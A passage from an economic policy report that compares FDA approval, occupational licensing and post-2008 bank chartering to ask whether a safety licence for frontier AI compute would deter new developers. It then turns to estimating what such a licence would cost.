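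New kinds of product can also be slow to win approval. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that a novel medical device takes about 34% longer to win approval than the first device to follow it. As a result, smaller developers were less likely to introduce a new kind of device.

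An AI regulator would have no history with any developer at first, but the companies it licensed early would build up a record with each new model. A start-up applying five years later would have no record. Even if someone else paid for its evaluations, the officials reading them would still be unfamiliar with the company.

### What happened when the rules became lighter

If strict approval keeps small firms out, more of them should enter when it is relaxed. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that many more firms entered and prices fell after 2017, when American regulators made it easier to sell generic drugs (copies of medicines whose patents have expired). It also estimates that easier entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from having fewer new drugs.

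Medical devices provide a better test, because the FDA has relaxed the rules for some types and not others. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. For a Class III device, a company generally has to provide clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. For a Class II device, the company usually only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Class I devices generally only need to be registered. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites both averages from a survey of 204 mostly young firms.

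The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class, which has lighter rules. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that stayed in their class and with others that moved later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, and companies had found the moves hard to predict, so the lighter rules probably caused the differences that appeared afterwards.

The FDA moved twelve types of medical device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and new device submissions both rose by at least 140%. The number of first-time entrants rose by 600%, from about one firm every ten years for a typical device type to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Rogers also checked whether the new firms belonged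 to large companies, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was a subsidiary.

The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the price of procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, serious injuries did not change by a statistically significant amount, although Rogers's preferred estimate for hospitalisations rose. Surprisingly, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% after moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers thinks the main reason is legal liability. Companies could often defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with the FDA's rules, and losing that defence gave them more reason to make their devices safe. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost this protection, safety did not improve, which fits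 his explanation.

Small companies improved safety less, probably because a firm with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Lawsuits are therefore the weakest deterrent for the firms that gain most from lighter approval. Rogers suggests requiring these firms to carry liability insurance, but the premium would be another compliance cost.

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, Fiedler questions the safety data. The FDA's database did not include reports from manufacturers until 1996, shortly before many of the moves to Class I, so the earlier trends may be unreliable. Rogers replies in the current version that companies face strict enforcement if they fail to report serious injuries, and that a change in reporting would probably have shown up in 2015 as well.

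Fiedler also doubts that the results apply widely, since the devices that moved out of Class III were very different from those that stayed. Rogers himself limits the safety findings to mature products, estimating that a move from Class III to Class II is unlikely to make a device less safe once that type has existed for about 30 years. Frontier AI models are much newer, so his safety results offer little support for lighter rules on them.

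In a 2023 summary for the Cato Institute, Rogers reported that moves from Class III to Class II led to a tenfold rise in new entry and a 40% fall in the price of procedures. In the 2025 version of the study, the rise is sevenfold and there is no clear change in price. The effect on entry is still very large, but it reflects both lower costs and shorter delays, which the study does not separate.

### How small biotechnology firms get drugs approved

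Small biotechnology companies now originate many new drugs, although the history of the 1960s might suggest that small firms have no place in the industry. Many of the smaller firms that Carpenter and colleagues studied had never sold a product when they applied for approval. Such firms survive largely because someone else pays for their trials.

Venture capital funds cover much of the early cost and spread the risk across many firms. A firm with one drug in trials and a one-in-ten chance of success will probably fail. A fund that owns part of 20 such firms has an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, if their results are independent. This gives small firms some of the protection that a large company gets from testing many drugs at once. In exchange, founders give up part of their ownership and usually some control.

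Small firms can fund the later trials by partnering with large companies. Carpenter and colleagues describe how one firm may discover a drug and license it to another for clinical development. The discoverer receives an upfront payment and milestone payments as the drug progresses, and a third company may end up selling it.

An example with invented numbers shows what the small firm gives up. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion if approved, has a one-in-ten chance of approval and needs trials that cost $60 million. The project is worth $40 million on average after trial costs, but the small firm cannot raise the money. A large company offers to run the trials, pay $10 million now and pay another $100 million on approval. This deal is worth $20 million on average to the small firm, which keeps the first $10 million even if the drug fails. But if the drug succeeds, the small firm gets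 only $110 million of the $1 billion. If no other company could run the trials, the large company could offer even less.

Large companies also buy biotechnology start-ups outright. A buyer that already sells a competing drug may have a reason to drop the start-up's drug. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025) cites research by Cunningham and colleagues on whether takeovers make drug projects more likely to end before launch.

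Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies that introduced drugs, not the ones that invented them, so their findings are consistent with the success of small biotechnology firms. An industry can have hundreds of small inventors while a few large companies bring most products to market. High approval costs may have changed what small firms do more than whether they exist.

A small AI developer would find this arrangement harder to copy. A biotechnology firm can patent a molecule before the expensive trials begin, so it has something to sell to a partner. An AI developer that needed a licence before a large training run would have to find a partner when it had only a plan and a team. The companies best able to help would often be the frontier developers it hoped to compete with. If the licence were required only before release, the small developer would be in a better position because it would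 already have a model to show.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 1962 amendments had such large effects partly because trials make up much of the cost of a new drug. In the Cournot formula from the previous section, multiplying the cost of entry by 1.8 to 2.3 would reduce 51 firms to between 33 and 37. The number of firms with a new drug fell further, to 23, so the other causes could account for much of the decline. An AI licence would have a comparable effect only if qualifying for it cost about as much as everything else a developer must spend to enter, mainly on training, and both amounts have to be measured.

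## What does occupational licensing show about who gets in?

An occupational licence is a government's permission to do a particular job, and about one in five employed American adults holds one. Workers usually have to complete training, pass exams and pay fees before they can earn anything from the trade. Many occupations need a licence in some states but not in others, and economists have learned a lot by comparing those states. They can't make the same comparison for drug approval within the United States, because a single agency sets the rules for the whole country.

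### Training, exams and fees

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, show how much licensing requirements vary. A plumber in Rhode Island had to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years of experience. A pest controller in Oregon had to be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. A painting contractor in Massachusetts only had to pay $250.

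For plumbers, the cost of a licence is fixed and sunk, and usually consists mostly of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee plumber earns $10,000 a year less than a qualified one. Over five years, the trainee would give up $50,000 in earnings, nearly 70 times the Rhode Island fee.

### How many people stay out

Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared states that license an occupation with states that do not, and found that licensing reduced the number of people doing the job by about 17%. When they compared only counties along state borders, where workers on both sides face similar local conditions, the reduction was 27%. It was between 28% and 33% when they used other survey years, another source of licensing data or a different benchmark occupation. However, the border counties were in fewer than 20 states.

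The border comparison may also overstate the effect of a nationwide licence. *Occupational Licensing Effects on Firm Entry and Employment* (2020) finds that new firms near a state border were more likely to open on the side where licences cost less. Some of the workers missing from the costlier side may therefore have set up across the border. A compute licence in one country could similarly lead developers to rent chips abroad.

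Blair and Chung also tested whether particular requirements, such as exams or continuing education, kept more people out. When they compared whole states, licences that took more than a month to get had about twice the effect of others. At state borders, no requirement made a statistically significant difference once Blair and Chung considered all of them together.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) use differences between states in the share of workers who hold a licence. They estimate that licensing a whole occupation reduces employment by 29% and raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%. Similarly, in the Cournot model, a higher entry cost leads to fewer firms, each selling more at a higher price.

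They also estimated that licensing reduces the combined gain to workers and customers from the occupation's services by about 12%. Customers bear 30% of the loss, because the higher value they place on licensed work offsets only about 80% of the price increase. Workers bear the other 70%, because their higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

### Child-care centres

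Rules for child-care centres are a closer parallel to an AI licence because they apply to businesses. States typically limit how many children each carer may look after and set minimum qualifications for staff. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) tracked individual centres and local markets over time so they could account for lasting differences between states and, where possible, between centres. They found that regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas.

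A centre in a poor area cannot charge much, so it has less income to cover the cost of a new rule. Two AI developers of the same size could also differ in how much they can afford. One that sells to banks might easily pay for a licence that would drive out a developer that serves schools or publishes its weights for free.

Hotz and Xiao's result shows that safety and quality rules can reduce the number of childcare providers, but it does not isolate the effect of fixed costs, which are the same for every provider. A limit on the number of children per carer raises the cost of every place, so its total cost grows with the size of the centre. Some centres may have closed because parents could not afford higher fees, which could happen to large centres as well as small ones.

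### Do customers notice?

Farronato and colleagues studied more than a million requests for work on an American website where customers hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Tradespeople could upload proof of a licence, and the website displayed a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The badge made no detectable difference to a tradesperson's chance of getting a job, but a first customer review clearly improved it.

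In a separate survey of about 5,200 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing the provider. But 53% supported licensing laws and only 16% opposed them. Many customers may therefore have relied on the law to remove the worst providers. The 2024 version of the study adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

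The researchers also compared strict and lenient states. Requirements like those for Rhode Island's plumbers came with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices than requirements like those for Oregon's pest controllers. Where the rules were stricter, customers were no more likely to leave five-star reviews, use the website again or request more work, so there is little sign of the trust that might help an unknown AI developer win customers. However, a hospital buying an AI system would probably check more carefully than a homeowner hiring a painter.

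### Exempting the people already inside

When a state introduces a licence or makes one harder to get, it often exempts existing workers from the new requirements, which is called grandfathering. Han and Kleiner studied 75 years of licensing history for 15 occupations that every state licenses, and found that licensing raised the wages of grandfathered workers by almost 5%. States also tended to raise the requirements for newcomers over time. Grandfathering helps explain why workers often support licensing even though Kleiner and Soltas find that it makes workers worse off on average. Existing workers get the higher wages without having to pay for the training that later entrants need.

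Grandfathering can make the harm to competition harder to see by delaying it. In the earlier Cournot example, the low-cost market supported nine firms, each of which had paid $20 million to enter. A $10 million licence required of every firm would cut the number to seven. If the nine existing firms were exempt, they would all stay and the price would not change.

But if one of the nine firms later failed and no licence were required, a newcomer would replace it, because the ninth firm in this market earns $21 million. With the licence, a newcomer would have to spend $30 million, and it could not expect to earn that much until only six of the original firms were left. Each of those six would then be earning $43 million, about twice as much as at the start. Counting firms in the first few years would not reveal this harm.

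A government is unlikely to completely exempt frontier developers from a compute licence, since their models are the main reason for having one. Partial exemptions are more plausible. A law could let existing developers keep training while the regulator considered their applications, but make newcomers wait for approval. It could also exempt models that were already on sale. If the security standard rose from SL3 to SL4, the regulator might let companies already licensed under SL3 stay at that level, while a start-up would have to meet SL4 from the beginning.

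Licences that expire would limit this advantage if every developer had to meet the current standard to renew, but incumbents could still afford the upgrade more easily.

### Licensing boards run by the trade

American states usually leave occupational licensing to boards, most of which can make rules. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) examined the laws governing all 1,790 boards and found that they require 1,515 of the boards (85%) to have a majority of members who currently work in a profession the board regulates. The professions have even more control in practice, because seats reserved for the public often stay empty and the public members of some boards cannot vote.

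By law, six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, dentists complained that people without dental licences were whitening teeth more cheaply. According to a 2015 Supreme Court ruling (text on FindLaw), few of the complaints mentioned possible harm to customers. Most of the board's members earned substantial fees from whitening, and its chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle" with the newcomers.

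State law did not say that whitening was dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 official letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The newcomers left the market. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the trade is exempt from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto them and not take part in the market itself.

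Cosmetology boards have also tried to expand what they regulate. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes how they sought control over African-style hair braiding as it became popular, which reduced the number of licensed braiders and raised prices.

A government agency would probably issue compute licences, so AI developers would not elect their regulators as North Carolina's dentists elected members of their board. Besides lobbying, developers could still gain influence through the technical standards. Much of the expertise in testing and securing frontier models is inside the companies that build them, so an agency might ask them to help write the requirements. They could recommend a security design they already use, which a newcomer would find expensive to copy. They could also propose a definition of a training run broad enough to cover start-ups adapting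 existing models, much as the dental board treated teeth whitening as dentistry.

An agency could take the companies' advice without giving them a vote. Allensworth's findings suggest that adding a few public members would not be enough, especially if they lacked the time or technical knowledge to challenge the experts.

Organised trades also help bring about licensing. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) studied laws passed between 1870 and 2020. Across nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association forming there. Some associations may have formed because a law already looked likely, in which case this figure would overstate their influence. However, the researchers also found that occupations facing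 more competition from immigrants were more likely to become regulated.

States seldom repealed licences once they introduced them. More than half of the milder rules, which only required workers to register or reserved a job title for people with a certificate, were eventually replaced by licences. Registration and disclosure rules for AI developers could become stricter in the same way.

### The case that licences improve quality

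Defenders of licensing can point to Carollo and colleagues' finding that states were more likely to license work in which mistakes could seriously harm customers, and tended to license it earlier, although licensing later spread to less risky jobs. Hotz and Xiao show that regulation can improve a service even as it reduces the number of providers. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2023) reports lasting health benefits from midwifery laws.

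Such findings are uncommon. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, dentists, accountants and several other occupations in which stricter licensing had no effect on quality or made it worse. Stricter rules for teachers improved quality somewhat, mostly in high-income areas. But much of this research compares stricter requirements with weaker ones, so it cannot show that a basic requirement is useless. For example, a second exam for electricians may add little even if the first one keeps out people whose work would cause fires.

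Kleiner and Soltas's main estimates also leave out the occupations with the strongest case for a licence. Every state licenses doctors, for example, so there are no states without a licence to compare against. Kleiner and Soltas extended the trend from the occupations they could compare and estimated that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50% in occupations that every state licenses. That would make those licences worthwhile, but the estimate depends on the trend holding outside the range of the data.

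### From workers to companies

These estimates mostly concern licences for individuals, whereas an AI licence would apply to a company. A plumbing firm with 50 plumbers may need 50 licences, so its licensing costs rise with its size and give it little advantage over a firm with five. An AI developer would need one company-wide safety system however many customers it had. Occupational licensing could therefore keep many people out of a trade without helping large firms, while an AI licence could help large firms even if it kept out far fewer applicants.

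A trainee has to gain five years of experience personally, but a new AI company can hire people who have already built a safety programme elsewhere. The licence would also probably be a smaller share of the cost of entry for an AI company than for a painter, who needs little else besides brushes, a ladder and a van. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that an AI licence would reduce the number of developers by 17% or 29%.

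The 12% welfare loss is no better as a guide, because Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of a licence by what customers will pay for it. They acknowledge that this leaves out harm to other people, such as pedestrians passing an unsafe building site. The omission hardly matters for a bad paint job, but an AI licence would be meant to prevent harms such as a biological attack, whose victims might never have used the model. Customer reviews could not replace the licence, because they would come too late to prevent such a disaster.

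The evidence on grandfathering and licensing boards applies more directly to AI, because it depends on what incumbents stand to gain from keeping competitors out. Dentists tried to keep competitors out of teeth whitening, and a frontier developer with only a few rivals would have more reason to seek rules that excluded another. Banking is a better guide to how many companies a licence would exclude, because a new bank needs the regulator's permission as a company before it can open.

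## Did financial regulation push out small banks and stop new ones?

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, American regulators imposed many new rules on banks, and for several years almost no new banks opened. Small banks clearly spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large ones do, but economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have reached different conclusions about whether that cost stopped new banks from opening.

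### Why much of the cost is fixed

A new bank needs a charter, which is its licence to operate, and approval for federal deposit insurance. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) puts the median application fee across the states at only $3,000. The median state also required $1.5 million in capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. But the bank can lend or invest that money, so unlike the money spent on a safety assessment, it is not a sunk cost.

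Running a compliance system costs more than applying. Before it serves its first customer, a bank needs software to produce the reports regulators require, written anti-money-laundering procedures and someone responsible for those procedures. Staff then have to prepare for regular examinations and keep up with new rules. Between 2008 and 2019, regulators adopted 157 rules and programmes that applied to community banks (small banks that mostly serve their local area), or one every 28 days. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) cites this count from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Even a bank with only 20 employees needs someone to find out what each rule requires.

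Some compliance costs grow with the business. For example, staff must check each new customer's identity, so a bank that opens twice as many accounts spends about twice as long on these checks.

### What the surveys measure

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, surveys community banks every year and asks them to estimate how much of their spending in five categories results from regulation. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, compared the smallest quarter of respondents with the largest quarter from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, each bank in the smallest quarter had less than $188 million in assets, and each bank in the largest had more than $922 million. CSBS (2025) gives newer averages for 268 banks with assets of up to $10 billion.

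| Share of spending attributed to compliance | Smallest quarter, 2024 | Largest quarter, 2024 | All respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 13.9% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Data processing | 18.0% | 11.1% | 17.3% |
| Legal services | 22.9% | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Accounting and auditing | 49.9% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| Consulting | 49.3% | 19.5% | 28.5% |

The smallest banks reported spending a higher share on compliance in every category in all ten years. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, except in legal services. But across the whole economy, the smallest firms spend the smallest share on compliance. Banking may differ because even a tiny bank needs a full compliance system.

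These figures are bankers' own estimates, because bank accounts do not separate compliance from other costs. A banker may count an audit that the bank would have bought anyway. Only about one bank in ten takes part, and bankers have a reason to report high figures because Congress sees the results. But if all bankers exaggerated by the same proportion, that would not explain why small banks report a higher share than large ones. A government study of seven banks also found the highest share at those with less than $1 billion in assets, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Smaller Banks Face Largest Proportional Regulatory Burden* (2013).

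The consulting gap is the largest in the table and probably the most misleading. A small bank may hire a compliance consultant because it cannot justify a full-time expert, while a large bank employs its own experts and uses consultants for other projects. Staff costs are a better guide, since they make up about 60% of compliance spending.

### From cost share to closure

American Banker's opinion article *Community banks need compliance relief from Washington* uses the same survey to argue that regulation is pushing the smallest banks "toward extinction". The survey cannot show this, because only banks still open can answer it.

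To estimate the disadvantage roughly, suppose a bank with $150 million in assets spends 3% of that, or $4.5 million, on overheads each year. Staff account for 54% of overheads at community banks, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. At the 2024 shares, this bank would spend about $338,000 on compliance staff, compared with $233,000 if its share were as low as a large bank's. If it earned 1% on its assets, within the usual range for small banks, the extra $105,000 would equal about 7% of its $1.5 million profit.

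That would reduce the owners' return but probably not close the bank. Compliance as a whole costs far more, and Dodd Frank Update's *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015) gives the total in its title. But larger banks pay most of that too, so only the extra amount that small banks pay puts them at a disadvantage.

New banks are more fragile than existing ones. In Adams and Gramlich's data, the average new bank had $33 million in assets and lost nearly 3% of that, or about $900,000, in its first year. Hiring one more compliance officer for $100,000 would increase the loss by more than a tenth. Regulation could therefore deter new banks even if it rarely closed existing banks.

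### Existing banks closed at the usual rate

The number of American banks fell by 14% between 2007 and 2013, with the largest decline among the smallest banks. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks had failed or merged at about the same overall rate as before the crisis, but far fewer new ones had opened. None opened in 2012 and only one in 2013, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania.

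*Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) describes a simulation by McCord and Prescott in which new banks kept opening at a more typical rate. The number of banks fell by 269 in the simulation, instead of 836. The lack of new banks therefore explains about two-thirds of the decline, but the simulation does not show why they stopped opening.

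McCord and colleagues think regulation may be part of the reason. In 2009 the FDIC made new banks meet higher capital requirements and undergo more frequent examinations for seven years instead of three. The founders of the Bank of Bird-in-Hand said the application process was much longer and more intensive than in the past. In a survey of community banks, the median number of compliance staff rose from one to two in the three years after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main banking law passed in response to the crisis. But overheads at banks with less than $1 billion in assets did not rise significantly relative to assets between 2007 and 2013. Any increase in compliance costs was therefore either small or hidden by savings elsewhere.

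Lighter regulation can also reduce the number of small banks. The United States had at least 12,000 independent banks in 1980 and fewer than 7,000 in 2000. During those years, the states and Congress removed most limits on where banks could open branches. Those limits had protected small local banks from larger competitors.

### How much was due to the economy?

Adams and Gramlich used data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening depended on local population and income and on national interest rates. A version starting in 1999 also included unemployment and residents' credit records. For each major banking law, they added a variable that switches on when the law takes effect, including one that switches on in 2010.

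Interest rates matter because a new bank has no older loans that still pay higher rates. When the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero, new banks could earn very little from lending. The shorter version of the model gives these predictions:

| Economic conditions | Post-2010 variable | New banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | Off | 136 |
| As in 2013 | Off | 34 |
| As in 2006 | On | 9 |

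The weaker economy and lower interest rates alone would have reduced the number of new banks by 75%. Whatever changed in 2010 would have reduced it by 94%, even in a healthy economy. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the effects multiply. The economy and interest rates would have left a quarter of the new banks, and the 2010 change would have left about 6% of that quarter, or roughly two banks a year.

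Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the fall to 93% of it. The post-2010 variable captures everything that changed nationwide around that time, including new rules and investors' greater fear of risk. The rules applied to every county at once, so their effect could not be isolated by comparing affected counties with unaffected ones. The 75% estimate therefore does not mean that regulation caused at most 25% of the fall.

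Some evidence suggests that new-bank rules were not the whole explanation. Existing banks also expanded into new areas far less often, although the FDIC's longer probation period did not apply to them. But the 75% estimate depends partly on the model's assumption that a fall in interest rates from 1% to 0.1% matters as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. Without that assumption, the economy explains less of the decline. McCord and colleagues also point out that banks' net income from interest was no higher in the recoveries after the 1981–82 and 2001 recessions, yet many more new banks opened then.

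### When interest rates rose again

Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. If low rates had been the main obstacle to new banks, many more should have opened. Only nine did in 2023, according to Jones and colleagues. An average of fewer than seven opened each year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006. Adams and Gramlich's model also predicts nine for a healthy economy with the post-2010 variable switched on, so whatever that variable captured seems to have lasted.

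Jones and colleagues think technology is the main reason fewer new banks have opened. They compared the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with economic conditions, regulation, population changes and national spending on information technology. Technology spending had the largest effect. Online banking allows a large bank to serve a town without opening a branch there, so fewer places need a new bank. A new bank also has to pay for its own computer systems, and regulation doesn't impose that fixed cost.

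Regulation had a smaller effect. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts 16 new banks a year. Cutting both regulation and opening capital by a large but realistic amount would add 13 according to the detailed results, or five to six according to the article's conclusion. Either way, the number would remain far below its earlier level.

Causes are also hard to separate in this study. It has only 64 annual observations, and technology spending rose over the period, so other long-term changes in banking could be mistaken for effects of technology. It measures regulation partly by counting pages in the Federal Register, the official journal of federal rules, and gives pages unrelated to banking the same weight as those about banks.

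Regulators have recently relaxed some requirements. In September 2026 they estimated that up to 188 more community banks could qualify for an 18-month examination cycle (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). But bankers may care more about other problems. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), they named interest margins and deposit growth as their two main external risks, as they had in 2025.

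### Mergers, shared vendors and capital rules

Counting new charters may overstate the decline in entry. Jones and colleagues note that investors can buy a small rural bank and use its charter to open a branch in a more attractive place. Similarly, a merger reduces the number of banks even if every branch stays open.

In the CSBS survey for 2025, 12% of respondents had seriously considered a takeover offer in the past year. They rated their inability to achieve economies of scale as the most important reason, though only about 33 banks answered that question. Compliance is part of that problem, but so are technology and other overheads.

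Small banks already share some fixed costs through core service providers, companies that run account and payment systems for many banks. If a new rule requires a $2 million software update, a provider with 500 client banks can recover the cost by charging each of them $4,000. But each bank still has to learn the rule, train its staff and answer examiners' questions. In 2024 the smallest banks attributed 18% of their data-processing costs to compliance, compared with 11% at the largest, so sharing providers has not removed the disadvantage. Changing provider is also difficult and expensive, which Jones and colleagues think gives providers less reason to improve their services. Siems suggests that a regulator or a cooperative could run a shared compliance system instead.

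Lower capital requirements could offset some of small banks' compliance costs, but only for banks that would hold less capital if the rules allowed it. In 2024 the smallest banks in Siems's study held capital equal to 12.6% of their assets, compared with 10.9% at the largest, so a lower minimum might make little difference to the small banks. A lower minimum could help a new bank more, because its founders have to raise the money before it opens, but a bank that starts with less capital is more likely to fail.

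### Measuring the effect of an AI licence

If a survey found that a mid-sized AI developer spent 10% of its budget on compliance and a frontier developer spent 1%, it would show that the burden was uneven, but not that the licence had kept anyone out. A fall in the number of new developers would not prove that either, because the rising cost of training could have caused it.

A government would therefore need to measure entry separately from the burden. Before the licence took effect, it could record how many developers were planning training runs above the threshold. It could then track how many applied, withdrew or were refused. Introducing the licence in stages would also help, because developers not yet covered would provide a comparison. Researchers had such a comparison when the FDA relaxed its rules for only some medical devices, but not when Congress changed banking law nationwide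 in 2010.

Even then, the small number of AI developers would make the effect hard to detect. If two new developers crossed the threshold each year on average, a year with none would still happen by chance about one time in seven. It could take several years to tell whether a licence had stopped new developers from entering.

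## How much would it cost to obtain and keep a licence?

A safety-conditioned compute licence might cost a mid-sized developer about $2 million to $44 million a year, depending on its conditions. No government has issued such a licence, so these totals add up the separate prices of staff, testing, audits, reports, fees, security and safeguards. People who work in the field have published estimates for audits, but the cost of protecting a model's weights depends on a guess about how many people the job would take.

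### Which costs are extra?

The cost of a licence excludes anything the developer would have spent anyway. Frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in system cards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but an existing system card meets this requirement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that already writes system cards will therefore pay almost nothing extra for the report.

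Complying with one state's law can also meet most of another's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore write them once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as a de facto national standard. A federal licence with similar conditions would add little to the costs of companies these laws already cover.

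Stricter conditions would add some costs even for those companies. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes "far beyond current industry practices", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The same licence can add more to a small developer's costs than to a large one's, because smaller developers often have less of what it requires already in place. Illinois, for example, will require an annual independent audit only of developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a federal licence required the same audit of every applicant, a large company could submit the one it already buys, while a start-up would have to pay for a new one.

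The estimates below are for a developer that has lawyers and ordinary company security but no programme for testing or containing dangerous capabilities.

### The Future Society's estimate

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy organisation The Future Society, was one of the first attempts to estimate the cost of safety duties for large models. The EU was about to settle the final text of its AI Act, and The Future Society wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models. The analysis estimated the extra cost of the most demanding version under negotiation, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, and divided it into three parts.

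1. **Internal evaluations.** A developer training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would need five extra staff for three months. Three would be legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year. Two would be researchers or red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) on about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements. The work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.
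2. **External evaluations.** Outside experts would work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, with a flat fee of €30,000 for support. The developer would lend them the equivalent of one and a half staff. An evaluation would last one month, or three months for a 10²⁶ FLOP model. One in ten models would fail at 10²⁴ FLOP and nine in ten at 10²⁶, and each failure would mean paying for a second evaluation.
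3. **Documentation and quality management.** This would cost €360,000 for a model of any size. The Future Society based the figure on the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
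| Total | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The largest model required 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance cost was only 1.7 times as high. The cost of compliance is therefore almost entirely fixed. If it had risen in proportion to investment, the developer of the largest model would have paid about €27 million.

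The Future Society assumed most of this pattern, including the flat cost of documentation and the modest increase in testing time, based on interviews with experts and public information about models such as GPT-4. The assumptions are reasonable because testing time depends little on a model's size, but the 1.7-fold increase is an estimate, not a measurement of what developers spent.

The 1.34% also depends on how much the developer of a 10²⁴ FLOP model spends on staff. The Future Society assumed that every developer had a wage bill of €41 million, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. That is two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. A company with a tenth of that wage bill would invest about €23 million, and compliance would cost 3.5% of that. All the percentages would be higher if developers rented their chips instead of buying them.

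The estimate leaves out costs that could be larger than the ones it includes. Article 28b required appropriate cybersecurity, but The Future Society did not estimate the cost of protecting model weights. It also left out safeguards on the deployed model, because it assumed that developers already filtered harmful outputs, and it did not count the cost of waiting for approval or the risk of refusal. The five extra staff it did count would add to a red-teaming system that it thought every affected company already had, but a new developer would have to build that system first.

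Estimates for other kinds of AI give much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for a system or model, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Future Society estimated €457 million for GPT-4 and about €1 million for compliance, whereas 17% of €457 million would be €78 million. When most of the compliance cost is fixed, a percentage taken from small projects overstates the cost for large ones.

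### How many hours would the reports take?

Under President Biden, the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, spread over at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours equally among 15 companies and gets 333 each. This is the lowest average consistent with the official estimate, because the average would be higher with fewer companies, reaching 1,000 hours with five.

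Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said the official figure was much too low. One executive, Peko Wan, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. She runs Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her estimate does not reflect experience of training frontier models.

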